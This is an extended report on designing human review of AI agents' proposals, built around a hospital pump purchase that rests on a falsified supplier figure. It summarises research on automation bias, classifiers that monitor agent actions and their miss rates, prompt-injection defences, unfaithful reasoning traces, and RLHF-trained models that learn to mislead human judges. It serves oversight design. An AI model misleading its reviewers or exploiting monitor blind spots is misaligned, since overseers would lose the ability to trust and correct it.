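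Pathologists abandoned correct judgements for wrong AI advice much less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again, this time with a prediction from a working AI. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 AI-supported assessments (about 7%), an expert who had been right without the AI followed a wrong prediction and got the answer wrong. In another 29, a correct prediction led an expert to correct a wrong estimate.

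The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so the chance that a pathologist yields to a wrong AI must be higher. But people who estimate the same image twice sometimes change their minds without any advice. The experts never did a second round alone, so some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. The AI's predictions brought the average estimate closer to the truth, even though harmful reversals across the threshold outnumbered helpful ones.

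Some researchers doubt that automation bias is a serious problem among professionals doing their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not find it all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while many of the other nine used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. When the bias did appear among experts doing realistic work, it was much weaker.

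Professionals can also trust an AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which AI assistance produced no average gain because the radiologists gave its output less weight than it deserved. A hospital that teaches its staff to distrust every proposal will also reject good ones.

This objection is a fair reason not to apply the worst figures to every workplace. It is less reassuring about corrupted premises. An experienced radiologist can read the mammogram and form an independent view, but a pump engineer has no comparable way to judge how often an unfamiliar pump fails.

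### Which proposals go to a person

Sending fewer proposals to people gives them more time for each one and, if the selection is good, makes faults more common among those they see. In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 proposals were corrupted. Suppose a filter passes 100 of the 1,000 to reviewers, including eight of the corrupted ones. With the same catch rate of 45% and false alarm rate of about 8% as before, reviewers would reject three or four corrupted proposals and about eight sound ones. Almost a third of their rejections would be justified, compared with one in nineteen without the filter.

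But the two corrupted proposals that the filter let through are never reviewed. To catch as many as they would without the filter, the reviewers would have to raise their catch rate from 45% to 56%. They might manage that with a tenth of the workload, but we shouldn't assume they would. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found a comparable trade-off when clinicians used a system that withholds its less certain predictions. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives.

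The choice of filter matters most. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, a researcher in medical AI at Harvard, that AI should read the scans it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians. An AI's confidence is a poor guide to corrupted premises, because an agent that has read a figure of 0.4% in an apparently official document has no reason to be unsure.

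Another option is to replace the person with an automated check. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a model that decides whether each action may go ahead. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to the testers, who had blocked 13.6%. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 harmful actions that agents had attempted in real sessions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Replacing the person with the classifier looks worthwhile for routine commands.

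The classifier would do little to stop the pump order, however. Anthropic gives it only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, leaving out the agent's explanations and everything the agent has read, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The classifier therefore wouldn't see the supplier's file, and an order for 200 pumps would match a manager's request for the best-value pump. A separate program scans incoming material for hidden instructions, but a false failure rate isn't an instruction. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

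A better filter for corrupted premises would use three conditions: the decision involves a lot of money, it can't be undone, and the deciding figure comes from someone who profits from the decision. The pump purchase meets all three, while most of a hospital's orders for gloves and paper would meet none.

### How many proposals one person handles, and how fast

The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, the gradual loss of attention in people who approve one request after another.

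The comparison may exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have clicked quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say that it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random. Even if fatigue explains the whole drop, shorter sessions would only bring the detection rate back to 17%, so a fresh reviewer reading a single prompt would still miss about five dangerous commands in six.

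Evidence on the effect of time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathologists a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Harmful reversals were equally common with and without it, at 19 of 280 assessments each. The estimates resulting from these reversals were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With the countdown, the experts also moved closer to the AI's predictions in general. Nineteen reversals in each condition are too few to tell whether time pressure makes them more frequent.

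In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the time participants took barely correlated with their accuracy, although slower participants were somewhat more accurate in a statistical model that controlled for other differences between them. Participants spent about as long on correct figures as on wrong ones (55 and 54 seconds), so the errors did not make them slow down. A minimum reading time would therefore achieve little unless reviewers also had something useful to do with the time.

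In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the damage also builds up over longer periods. They draw on an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. They recommend rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognise fatigue and making sure they keep doing some of the underlying work. Their position paper doesn't test whether these measures raise the catch rate.

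Even if their argument is right, rotation gives reviewers less experience with each kind of purchase. A manager who has bought pumps for years may remember that the supplier's last product also looked unusually reliable on paper, but someone on a one-month rotation would not. The hospital could keep the same person on pump purchases and rotate the routine approvals.

### Recording an estimate before seeing the AI's

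If reviewers write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, they can compare the two, and a large difference may prompt them to investigate. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 physicians diagnosed difficult cases. One group could consult the AI from the start. The other worked alone first, then received the AI's opinion with a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with their own.

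Physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.22). On final diagnoses and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (p = 0.026). Both groups scored above the 75% that physicians achieved before they saw any AI output.

We can learn little about corrupted premises from these results because the trial included no planted errors and the AI was usually right, scoring about as well alone as the physicians did with its help. Anything that makes people follow good advice more closely will raise their scores, but the same influence does harm when the advice rests on a false figure.

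In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, yet they still gave up about a third of the correct answers that the AI contradicted. No comparison group saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell whether committing first helped. The result does show that recording an estimate first doesn't reliably stop people from abandoning it.

In their trial, Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. If an agent adjusts its opinion to match the reviewer's, its agreement is false confirmation. The approval software should therefore withhold the reviewer's estimate from the agent until it has finished its own analysis.

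What the reviewer estimates also matters. A manager who is asked whether to buy the pumps can offer little more than a guess. It is more useful to ask how often a new pump from this supplier is likely to fail. The manager might write down 1%, the rate of the current pump, and then see that the proposal depends on a rate of 0.4%. The estimate can't show that 0.4% is false, but the manager now knows which number to check. The added time is modest. Cases in the AI-second group took 57 seconds longer on average than cases in the AI-first group, which took about ten and a half minutes, and the difference may be due to chance.

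### Requiring a specific check before approval

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), a well-known early study, tested ways to force people to think before they accept AI advice. Its 199 online participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants disliked the most effective designs the most, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited most.

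Newer experiments show that the content of the forced step matters. Chanda and colleagues required every physician to rate whether the sources supported the AI's answer. Many designers would choose this check, but a proposal that accurately reports a falsified file would pass it.

In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people had to complete an extra step only when they rejected a figure, and this led them to reject fewer figures. Many approval screens create the same bias, because approving takes one click while rejecting requires a written reason. But if approving takes more work than rejecting, hurried reviewers may reject sound proposals. The safest arrangement is probably to ask for the same entry whether the reviewer approves or rejects.

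For the pumps, that entry could be a failure rate from a source that the supplier does not control, with the source's name. A manager can tick a box saying "I have verified the facts" without verifying anything, but to fill in this field the manager has to find a number or invent one. Still, some managers will invent one or copy the figure from the proposal. The field also protects only against the corruption that its designer foresaw, so it would not expose a false price.

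### Making useful checks cheaper

Making a check easier has the same effect on the formula as raising the stakes, and it annoys people less. Vasconcelos and colleagues set out this reasoning in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five experiments, 731 participants solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. When checking was still laborious, people tended to accept the AI's answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to confirm.

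Few premises can be checked as directly as a path through a maze, which anyone can trace to see whether it reaches the exit. In the study by Beck and colleagues, every participant had the relevant table and rules on the screen, but detection rates differed greatly by type of error. People caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

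Designers should also consider which checks they make easier. A link to the supplier's file shortens a check to a few seconds, but the chance that this check exposes a falsified file is close to zero, so it is not worth making even when it is that quick. The call to another hospital costs $500 and has a real chance of exposing the falsification. If the purchasing department kept a shared register of pump failures, the same check might take five minutes and cost $10. By the earlier formula, it would then be worth making even if the manager thought that only one proposal in 10,000 was corrupted.

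### Training reviewers and choosing them

Training in how AI works does not make people immune to its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, which NEJM Clinician has summarised. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious clinical errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and the group exposed to the errors scored significantly lower.

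The trial had no untrained group, so the programme may have reduced the harm without preventing it. Comparing trained and untrained reviewers on the same planted errors would give stronger evidence for training. The peer-review trial by Schroter and colleagues made this comparison for journal manuscripts, and the benefit had faded within six months.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a survey experiment on military identification tasks in which cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, switched from their own answer to incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public. The gap cannot be attributed to their training there, because the academy selects its students, and they differ from the public in age, education and interest in the task.

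Choosing reviewers may matter as much as training them. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants about AI a week before the task, and the sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. They also rejected more correct figures. Four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, which gave suspicious people an advantage that would shrink or disappear in a review process where nearly every proposal is sound. Pathologists with more years of practice relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

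For the pump purchase, a reviewer's most useful quality is probably knowing where to find independent failure data. A hospital can teach that in an afternoon, and it doesn't depend on the reviewer staying alert.

### Whether heavier review defeats itself

People who build and use agents often object that more demanding review slows the work and ends in routine approval anyway. The way people use Claude Code is strong evidence for this. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 nearly half of the tool's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands skip the prompt, and most of those users had rules so broad that almost any code could run. About 62% had at some point switched off the prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

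*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports similar behaviour in interviews with 17 experienced developers. They wanted efficient oversight more than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, so other workplaces may differ. The developers understood the technology well, so their shortcuts are unlikely to reflect ignorance of the risks.

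This evidence shows that people rebel against frequent prompts about small matters, which doesn't mean they would treat a rare and demanding review the same way. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. The rejected plans show that people read plans and are willing to say no, but not that anyone detected a fault, since many of the rejections surely mean that the user wanted something different. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also did much of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could do and working out the plan with it.

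Mitchell and colleagues reply that delay at a few well-chosen points is worthwhile, because review without attention offers no protection. Their argument holds for a purchase the size of the pump order, since $500 and a day's delay are small beside a possible loss of $260,000. A compulsory check on a $300 order of gloves would not justify the delay and expense, and staff would mainly learn from it to click through the next one.

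If a real check costs too much, the hospital can instead reduce its loss from a false file. It could approve the pumps on condition that the supplier pays for every failure beyond 1% a year. Each pump would then cost the hospital at most $2,300 over five years, which is less than the current model costs, even if the true failure rate is 4% and nobody notices that the file is false.

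## How much of the AI's own explanation to show

Seeing the agent's rationale may not help reviewers judge a proposal when a premise is corrupted, because the agent writes the rationale from the same falsified inputs as the proposal. Designers of approval screens often put the rationale beside the proposal or one click away because they assume that seeing the reasoning improves reviewers' judgment.

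### What a rationale can tell a reviewer

A rationale should change a reviewer's mind only if it would probably look different when the proposal is wrong. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of corruption after reading = odds before reading × (chance of seeing this rationale if the proposal is corrupted ÷ chance of seeing it if the proposal is sound)

Suppose one proposal in a hundred is corrupted, so the odds of corruption are 1 to 99. If 90% of both sound and corrupted proposals come with a fluent, orderly rationale, reading such a rationale multiplies those odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1. The odds stay at 1 to 99, and the manager should be as worried as before.

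In the pump case the two chances are equal. The agent finds a failure rate of 0.4% in the supplier's file and writes the same explanation whether that figure is true or false, because everything it has read is the same in both cases. The figure may look suspiciously low, which is some evidence against it, but the manager can see that without the explanation. The explanation is more informative about the agent's own mistakes. If the agent had multiplied wrongly, the explanation might show the faulty step.

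Some features of a rationale are evidence about whether its premises are corrupted. Suppose that 90% of sound proposals quote a failure rate from a hospital with no ties to the supplier, but only 40% of corrupted ones do. Corrupted proposals are then six times as likely as sound ones to lack this figure (0.6 ÷ 0.1), so its absence raises the chance of corruption from 1% to 5.7%. If the figure is present, the chance falls to about 0.45%.

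### When that information is worth having

A rationale can change the probabilities and still be useless if it never changes which action is best. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They measure this using an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities, updates by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The value of a piece of information is how much it raises this decision-maker's expected payoff.

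The $500 call to another hospital was worth making if the chance of corruption exceeded one in 260. The manager should therefore call at 5.7%, and also at 0.45%, or about one in 225. The independent figure changes the manager's beliefs but not the decision, so on this measure it is worth nothing. If only 20% of corrupted proposals contained such a figure, its presence would lower the chance of corruption to about one in 450. The manager could then skip the call, and the hospital would gain about $190 per proposal on average.

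Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed by software from a model's inputs and its answer adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because that decision-maker could have worked out the explanation unaided. Real people can't extract everything from a long file, so an explanation can still help them use what is in it. But it can't give them information that isn't in the inputs, and nothing in the supplier's file shows that the file is false.

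Language models fit this theorem imperfectly because they also have information from their training. An agent might mention that pumps of this type rarely have a failure rate below 1%, which a manager who had only the file wouldn't know. That remark would be more useful to the manager than any explanation of the arithmetic.

### Misleading explanations that people trust

People do not weigh explanations as Bayes' rule recommends. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. An AI model wrote all the explanations to the researchers' specifications, which varied the kind of reasoning, kind of evidence, tone and visual presentation. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

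In about 65% of cases, people said they had relied on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for misleading explanations and 4.59 for honest ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That near-tie is less alarming than it looks, because people chose their reason after seeing the answer. Someone who recognised a wrong answer would often have attributed the rating to prior knowledge and so been left out of the comparison. Among ratings based on prior knowledge, trust was 5.76 for honest explanations and 4.47 for misleading ones. Across all cases, misleading explanations lowered trust by about 0.37 points, so participants as a group did notice something, though not much.

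The results also varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Trust with honest explanation | Trust with misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |

In medicine and business, people trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones. On easy questions, misleading explanations cut trust from 4.98 to 3.69, but on hard questions people trusted misleading explanations slightly more than honest ones. A hospital purchase that depends on an unfamiliar pump's failure rate combines these subjects with a hard question, which is about the least favourable combination in this study.

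Fan and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations persuade best when they resemble expert writing, with citations and statistics in a neutral tone. Their evidence is stronger for the citations than for the tone. They ranked combinations of the four features by how much more people trusted the misleading version than the honest one. Citations and statistics appear in four of the top ten combinations and none of the bottom ten. A neutral tone appears in six of the top ten and six of the bottom ten, although it earned more trust on average in most subjects. With 126 possible combinations, there are only about 49 misleading answers for each, so luck probably explains part of the ranking.

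The study's participants didn't have to approve or reject anything, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers catch corrupted premises. But it gives designers a reason to be wary of the polished, well-referenced paragraph that many of them would ask an agent to write.

### Why a valid argument is harder to resist

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured how explanations change beliefs. The 1,192 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict of "true" or "false", and could then revise their rating. Some participants also saw a reason for the verdict. About half of the verdicts were deceptive.

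A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

The study's title makes a stronger claim, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones do. This rests on how far people changed their ratings. Someone who already doubts a false headline has little room to move when an honest AI agrees, and a lot of room when a deceptive one objects. The larger movement may therefore reflect where people started. (One of the trivia examples also seems to have its labels reversed: it treats as deceptive the explanation that aircraft black boxes are orange, which they are.)

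The result most relevant to approval gates comes from Danry and colleagues, who checked whether each explanation, if true, would establish the AI's verdict. Deceptive explanations that failed this test were less effective at making people believe false headlines. People therefore seem to have some resistance to reasons that don't support the conclusion. That resistance doesn't help with the pump proposal, because its conclusion follows from its false premise.

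Knowing the subject didn't clearly protect people either. Those who rated themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation, although self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge.

### Rationales that blur right and wrong

An explanation can do harm even when it contains no lies. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found answers to common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. An AI model wrote arguments for and against each answer without adding facts about the situation.

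On a five-point scale, a supporting argument raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point, but it lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that people read a defence of something obvious as a hint that it isn't so obvious.

Together, these shifts made right and wrong answers look more alike. Without the supporting arguments, people rated right answers 1.76 points higher than wrong ones on one set and 1.94 points higher on the other. With the arguments, the gaps were 1.03 and 1.05, a drop of more than 40% on each set. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so the comparison is less well controlled than a single randomised experiment would be.

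Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, come closer to the decision at an approval gate. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them difficult science and mathematics problems that most could follow but not solve. Each participant saw eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

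| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people more likely to accept answers, whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this only weakly. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, which is an improvement. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both, but each percentage is based on about a hundred judgements. Even the largest gap in the right-hand column, between 58.0% and 46.9%, would arise by chance about one time in eight.

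People who could not check the answers themselves accepted roughly half of the wrong ones, whatever explanation they saw, so the safer reading is that no way of showing the explanation came close to solving the problem.

Reviewers sometimes know something that the agent doesn't, as when a pump engineer has heard complaints about the supplier. Showing them the agent's rationale can weaken that advantage too. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that the AI lacked a crucial fact about the cases. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with a brief version and 81.7% with an extensive one. The increase is small, but the reasoning gave them no good reason to agree more, because it could not have taken the missing fact into account.

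Missing steps are especially easy to overlook. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested readers on reasoning with deliberate flaws and found a low detection rate for omissions. The paper suggests that readers may supply the unstated premise themselves, as people do in conversation. For example, a manager who reads that the new pump "has a failure rate of 0.4%" may assume the figure covers the pump's whole life, even though the supplier measured only the first year.

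### Whether the reasoning on the screen produced the answer

An agent's rationale may not describe how it reached its recommendation, though reviewers usually assume it does. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the original text. Other systems write an explanation after they have settled on an answer.

Readers can't easily tell an AI's actual reasoning from an argument written afterwards. In the same experiment, one AI model answered the problems and a different one wrote the one-sided arguments. Participants found those arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with only 56.5% for the actual reasoning trace. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, although their judgements were right in only 55.8% of those cases. A designer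 who asks reviewers which explanations they find helpful may therefore end up choosing the most persuasive ones.

Reading the original trace doesn't solve this. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of a trace matter in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They took a model's reasoning about a simple arithmetic problem, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one. Eighty people then had to pick which of four earlier sentences had caused the change when removed.

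Participants picked the sentence that mattered 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Taking the most popular choice for each question raised this only to 40%. In one example, the model was calculating how far a runner sprints in a week, and the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," which most readers would skip as filler.

This test is stricter than a reviewer's job requires. Deleting a sentence that contains a vital number can leave the model's output unchanged, because the same number also appears in the question. Deleting a remark such as "let me break this down" may change what the model writes next without changing its final answer. People could therefore understand the arithmetic and still score low. The low score does show that they can't tell from reading alone what made the model write what it did, and neither education nor experience with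 AI helped.

A more reliable way to find out whether the failure rate drives the recommendation is to change the rate and run the agent again. If the agent still recommends the new pump at 2%, when the correct calculation favours the old one, its rationale misdescribed the decision. The manager will have learned something about the agent, but still won't know the new pump's true failure rate. Even a perfectly faithful rationale would only show that the agent read 0.4% in the supplier's file and treated it as true.

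### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

Developers train many language models on human ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters can't tell when a convincing answer is wrong, the training may reward it anyway. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in small models that are long out of date.

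In one task, a model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to judge whether it was right. They accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. With a different training signal, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. People also accepted faulty programs more often after the training. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but according to the human judges, the models had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence.

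Later work casts doubt on how generally this happens. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories short. In about 86–88% of cases, the model was not given enough of the story to work out the right answer. The software that scored its arguments was given none of the story, so it could reward only what sounded plausible. When they fixed these faults and used a newer model in one of the settings, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared.

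Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests on people, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. Their critique undermines the claim that ordinary training has this effect, but not the finding that people approved far more wrong answers from a model that had learned to argue persuasively without access to the facts. An agent working from a file with the bad years removed also argues without the facts, even if it has no incentive to mislead.

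### Where explanations help

The best result in favour of explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, an entrance exam for American law schools, with answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right. Those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%, better than the AI alone. They followed more of its correct answers (89.2%, against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5%, against 27.5%).

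The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles. People who saw the AI's explanation corrected only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could be due to chance.

The type of task probably accounts for the contrast. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text and see where it fails. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where explanations helped if they made checking easy. But LSAT questions test what follows from the facts given, never whether those facts are true. The 47.5% is evidence that a rationale helps people catch bad reasoning, but the pump proposal contains no bad reasoning.

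Guo and colleagues offer a way to tell in advance whether an explanation is likely to help. They compare three quantities: the most anyone could gain from the available information, how much of that gain people miss without the explanation, and how much people improve when they see it. If people already use nearly all the information, an explanation can add little.

They applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly on their own. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The two estimates overlap, so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information that they hadn't already used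 in their own decisions, and accuracy changed by no more than two points.

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation has to make an answer checkable to be useful. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) follows Fok and Weld, who argued in 2024 that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can also change how people use what they already know. For example, a warning that the model is unreliable on similar cases doesn't help an expert verify the answer, but it may lead them to trust their own judgement. Guo and colleagues seem right about corrupted premises. A manager who reads "the failure rate comes only from the supplier" still can't tell whether 0.4% is true, but knows whom to call to check it.

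### Four ways to show the rationale

**Showing the full explanation** is the option researchers have tested most. It worked well for logic questions, had mixed results for science problems, and made people a little too willing to agree when they knew something the AI did not. It suits proposals where the most likely fault is a mistake in reasoning that the reviewer can follow. A longer explanation seems to add little, since brief and extensive reasoning produced almost the same level of agreement.

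**Reviewers could see the explanation after making their first judgement.** Cohen and colleagues tried a version of this with 27 people and the visual puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but the explanation made them more confident without making them more accurate. Nobody saw everything at once, so the experiment can't show whether the delay itself helped.

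**Showing only the premises and the calculation** is an option that none of these experiments tested, but there are good reasons for it. For the pumps, the screen would list the prices, the failure rates, the cost of a failure and the five-year period, followed by the formula and its result. It could add that the purchase loses money if the new pump fails more than 1.4% of the time. The manager could then change a number and see how the result changes, which a written explanation doesn't allow. The screen could also include a question, such as "How sure are you that the failure rate is below 1.4%?" *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answer help them recognise flawed claims. The danger is that a tidy table of figures could itself persuade the manager, as the results on citations and statistics suggest. The screen would also leave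 out any doubts the agent expressed in its reasoning.

Many experiments have tested **withholding the explanation** by showing one group only the AI's answer. This did much worse than showing a full explanation on the logic questions and no better on the science problems, where people still accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers. Removing a persuasive explanation doesn't give reviewers a reason to object. Some designs also withhold the answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports that this reduces overreliance but often takes more time, and that it doesn't reliably make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

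For a purchase like the pumps, it is probably best to show the premises and calculation first, ask the manager for an expected failure rate, and only then offer the full rationale. The manager may still want it, for example to see whether the agent looked for a second source and what it found. This combination is a guess based on experiments on other tasks. The hospital could test it by giving two groups of reviewers the same planted errors, showing one group the rationale from the start and the other the premises first.

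## Recording where each premise came from

A screen can show the hospital manager where the 0.4% failure rate came from only if software recorded the supplier as its source when the agent opened the file. Without that record, the manager can only ask the agent, and the answer would come from the same model that wrote the proposal.

### What software records and what the agent reports

Wang and colleagues' survey of evidence tracing distinguishes provenance records by how they are made. The software running the agent can log an event as it happens, such as a file being opened. A person or another model can infer a link afterwards. The agent can also declare its own sources, for example by adding a citation. Wang and colleagues rate declared records as the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored note it never mentions.

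Suppose the agent cites a trade journal for the 0.4%, although it read the number only in the supplier's file. The journal seems a more reliable source than the supplier, but a reviewer could catch the false citation by checking a log of the files the agent opened.

In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) built a system that relies partly on declared records. Before each action, the agent must state where every value came from and whether it copied, derived or generated it. They describe these reports as "not fully trusted on their own", so Agent-Sentry also compares the action with past legitimate runs, checks sensitive values against a list of known ones, and passes unclear cases to a second model. It blocked 94.3% of the hidden instructions that would otherwise have succeeded and let through about 95% of legitimate runs. But they exclude attacks that change only what the agent writes,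 such as a wrong summary, and a false failure rate in a proposal is much closer to that than to an unauthorised action.

Software logs have gaps too. A log can show that the agent opened the supplier's file before recommending the new pump, but not whether the file changed the recommendation. Wang and colleagues point out that more detailed logging doesn't solve this problem. They would keep an ordinary step-by-step log and spend the money on the ability to replay a run with one input removed.

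Somebody may also alter the log. Wang and colleagues found that none of the provenance systems they reviewed was reported to have a way of revealing later changes. The hospital should therefore store its log where neither the agent nor the supplier can write to it.

### What to log for each premise

A useful record answers four questions about each premise. For the new pump's failure rate, it might look like this:

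| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Where did it come from? | Reliability file on the supplier's website, page 3, with the exact passage |
| Who could have changed it? | The supplier and anyone who can edit its website |
| When did the agent read it? | 3 November 2026 at 10:14, with a saved copy of the file |
| What happened to it on the way? | A model summarised the passage, then a program calculated 5 × 0.4% × $10,000 = $200 and added the price |

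The saved copy matters because the supplier can replace the file after the agent has read it. The manager would then follow the link and find a different document from the one the agent read.

For every summary, the log should keep both the original text and the summarized version. If the file says "0.4% in the first year of service" and the summary says "0.4% a year", the manager can compare the two and see where the qualification was dropped. With only a link to the file, the manager would have to read the whole document to find this.

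The record also has to stay attached when the agent saves a note for later. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that stores a document's contents in one session and uses them in a report days later. If the software keeps source labels only while a session runs, the agent retrieves the note with no record of its origin.

### How integrity labels pass through a calculation

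An integrity label states how far the system trusts a piece of data not to have been corrupted. The simplest scheme has two levels, trusted and untrusted. Software labels each input when the agent reads it, and anything derived from several inputs takes the lowest level among them:

trust(result) = min(trust(input 1), trust(input 2), …)

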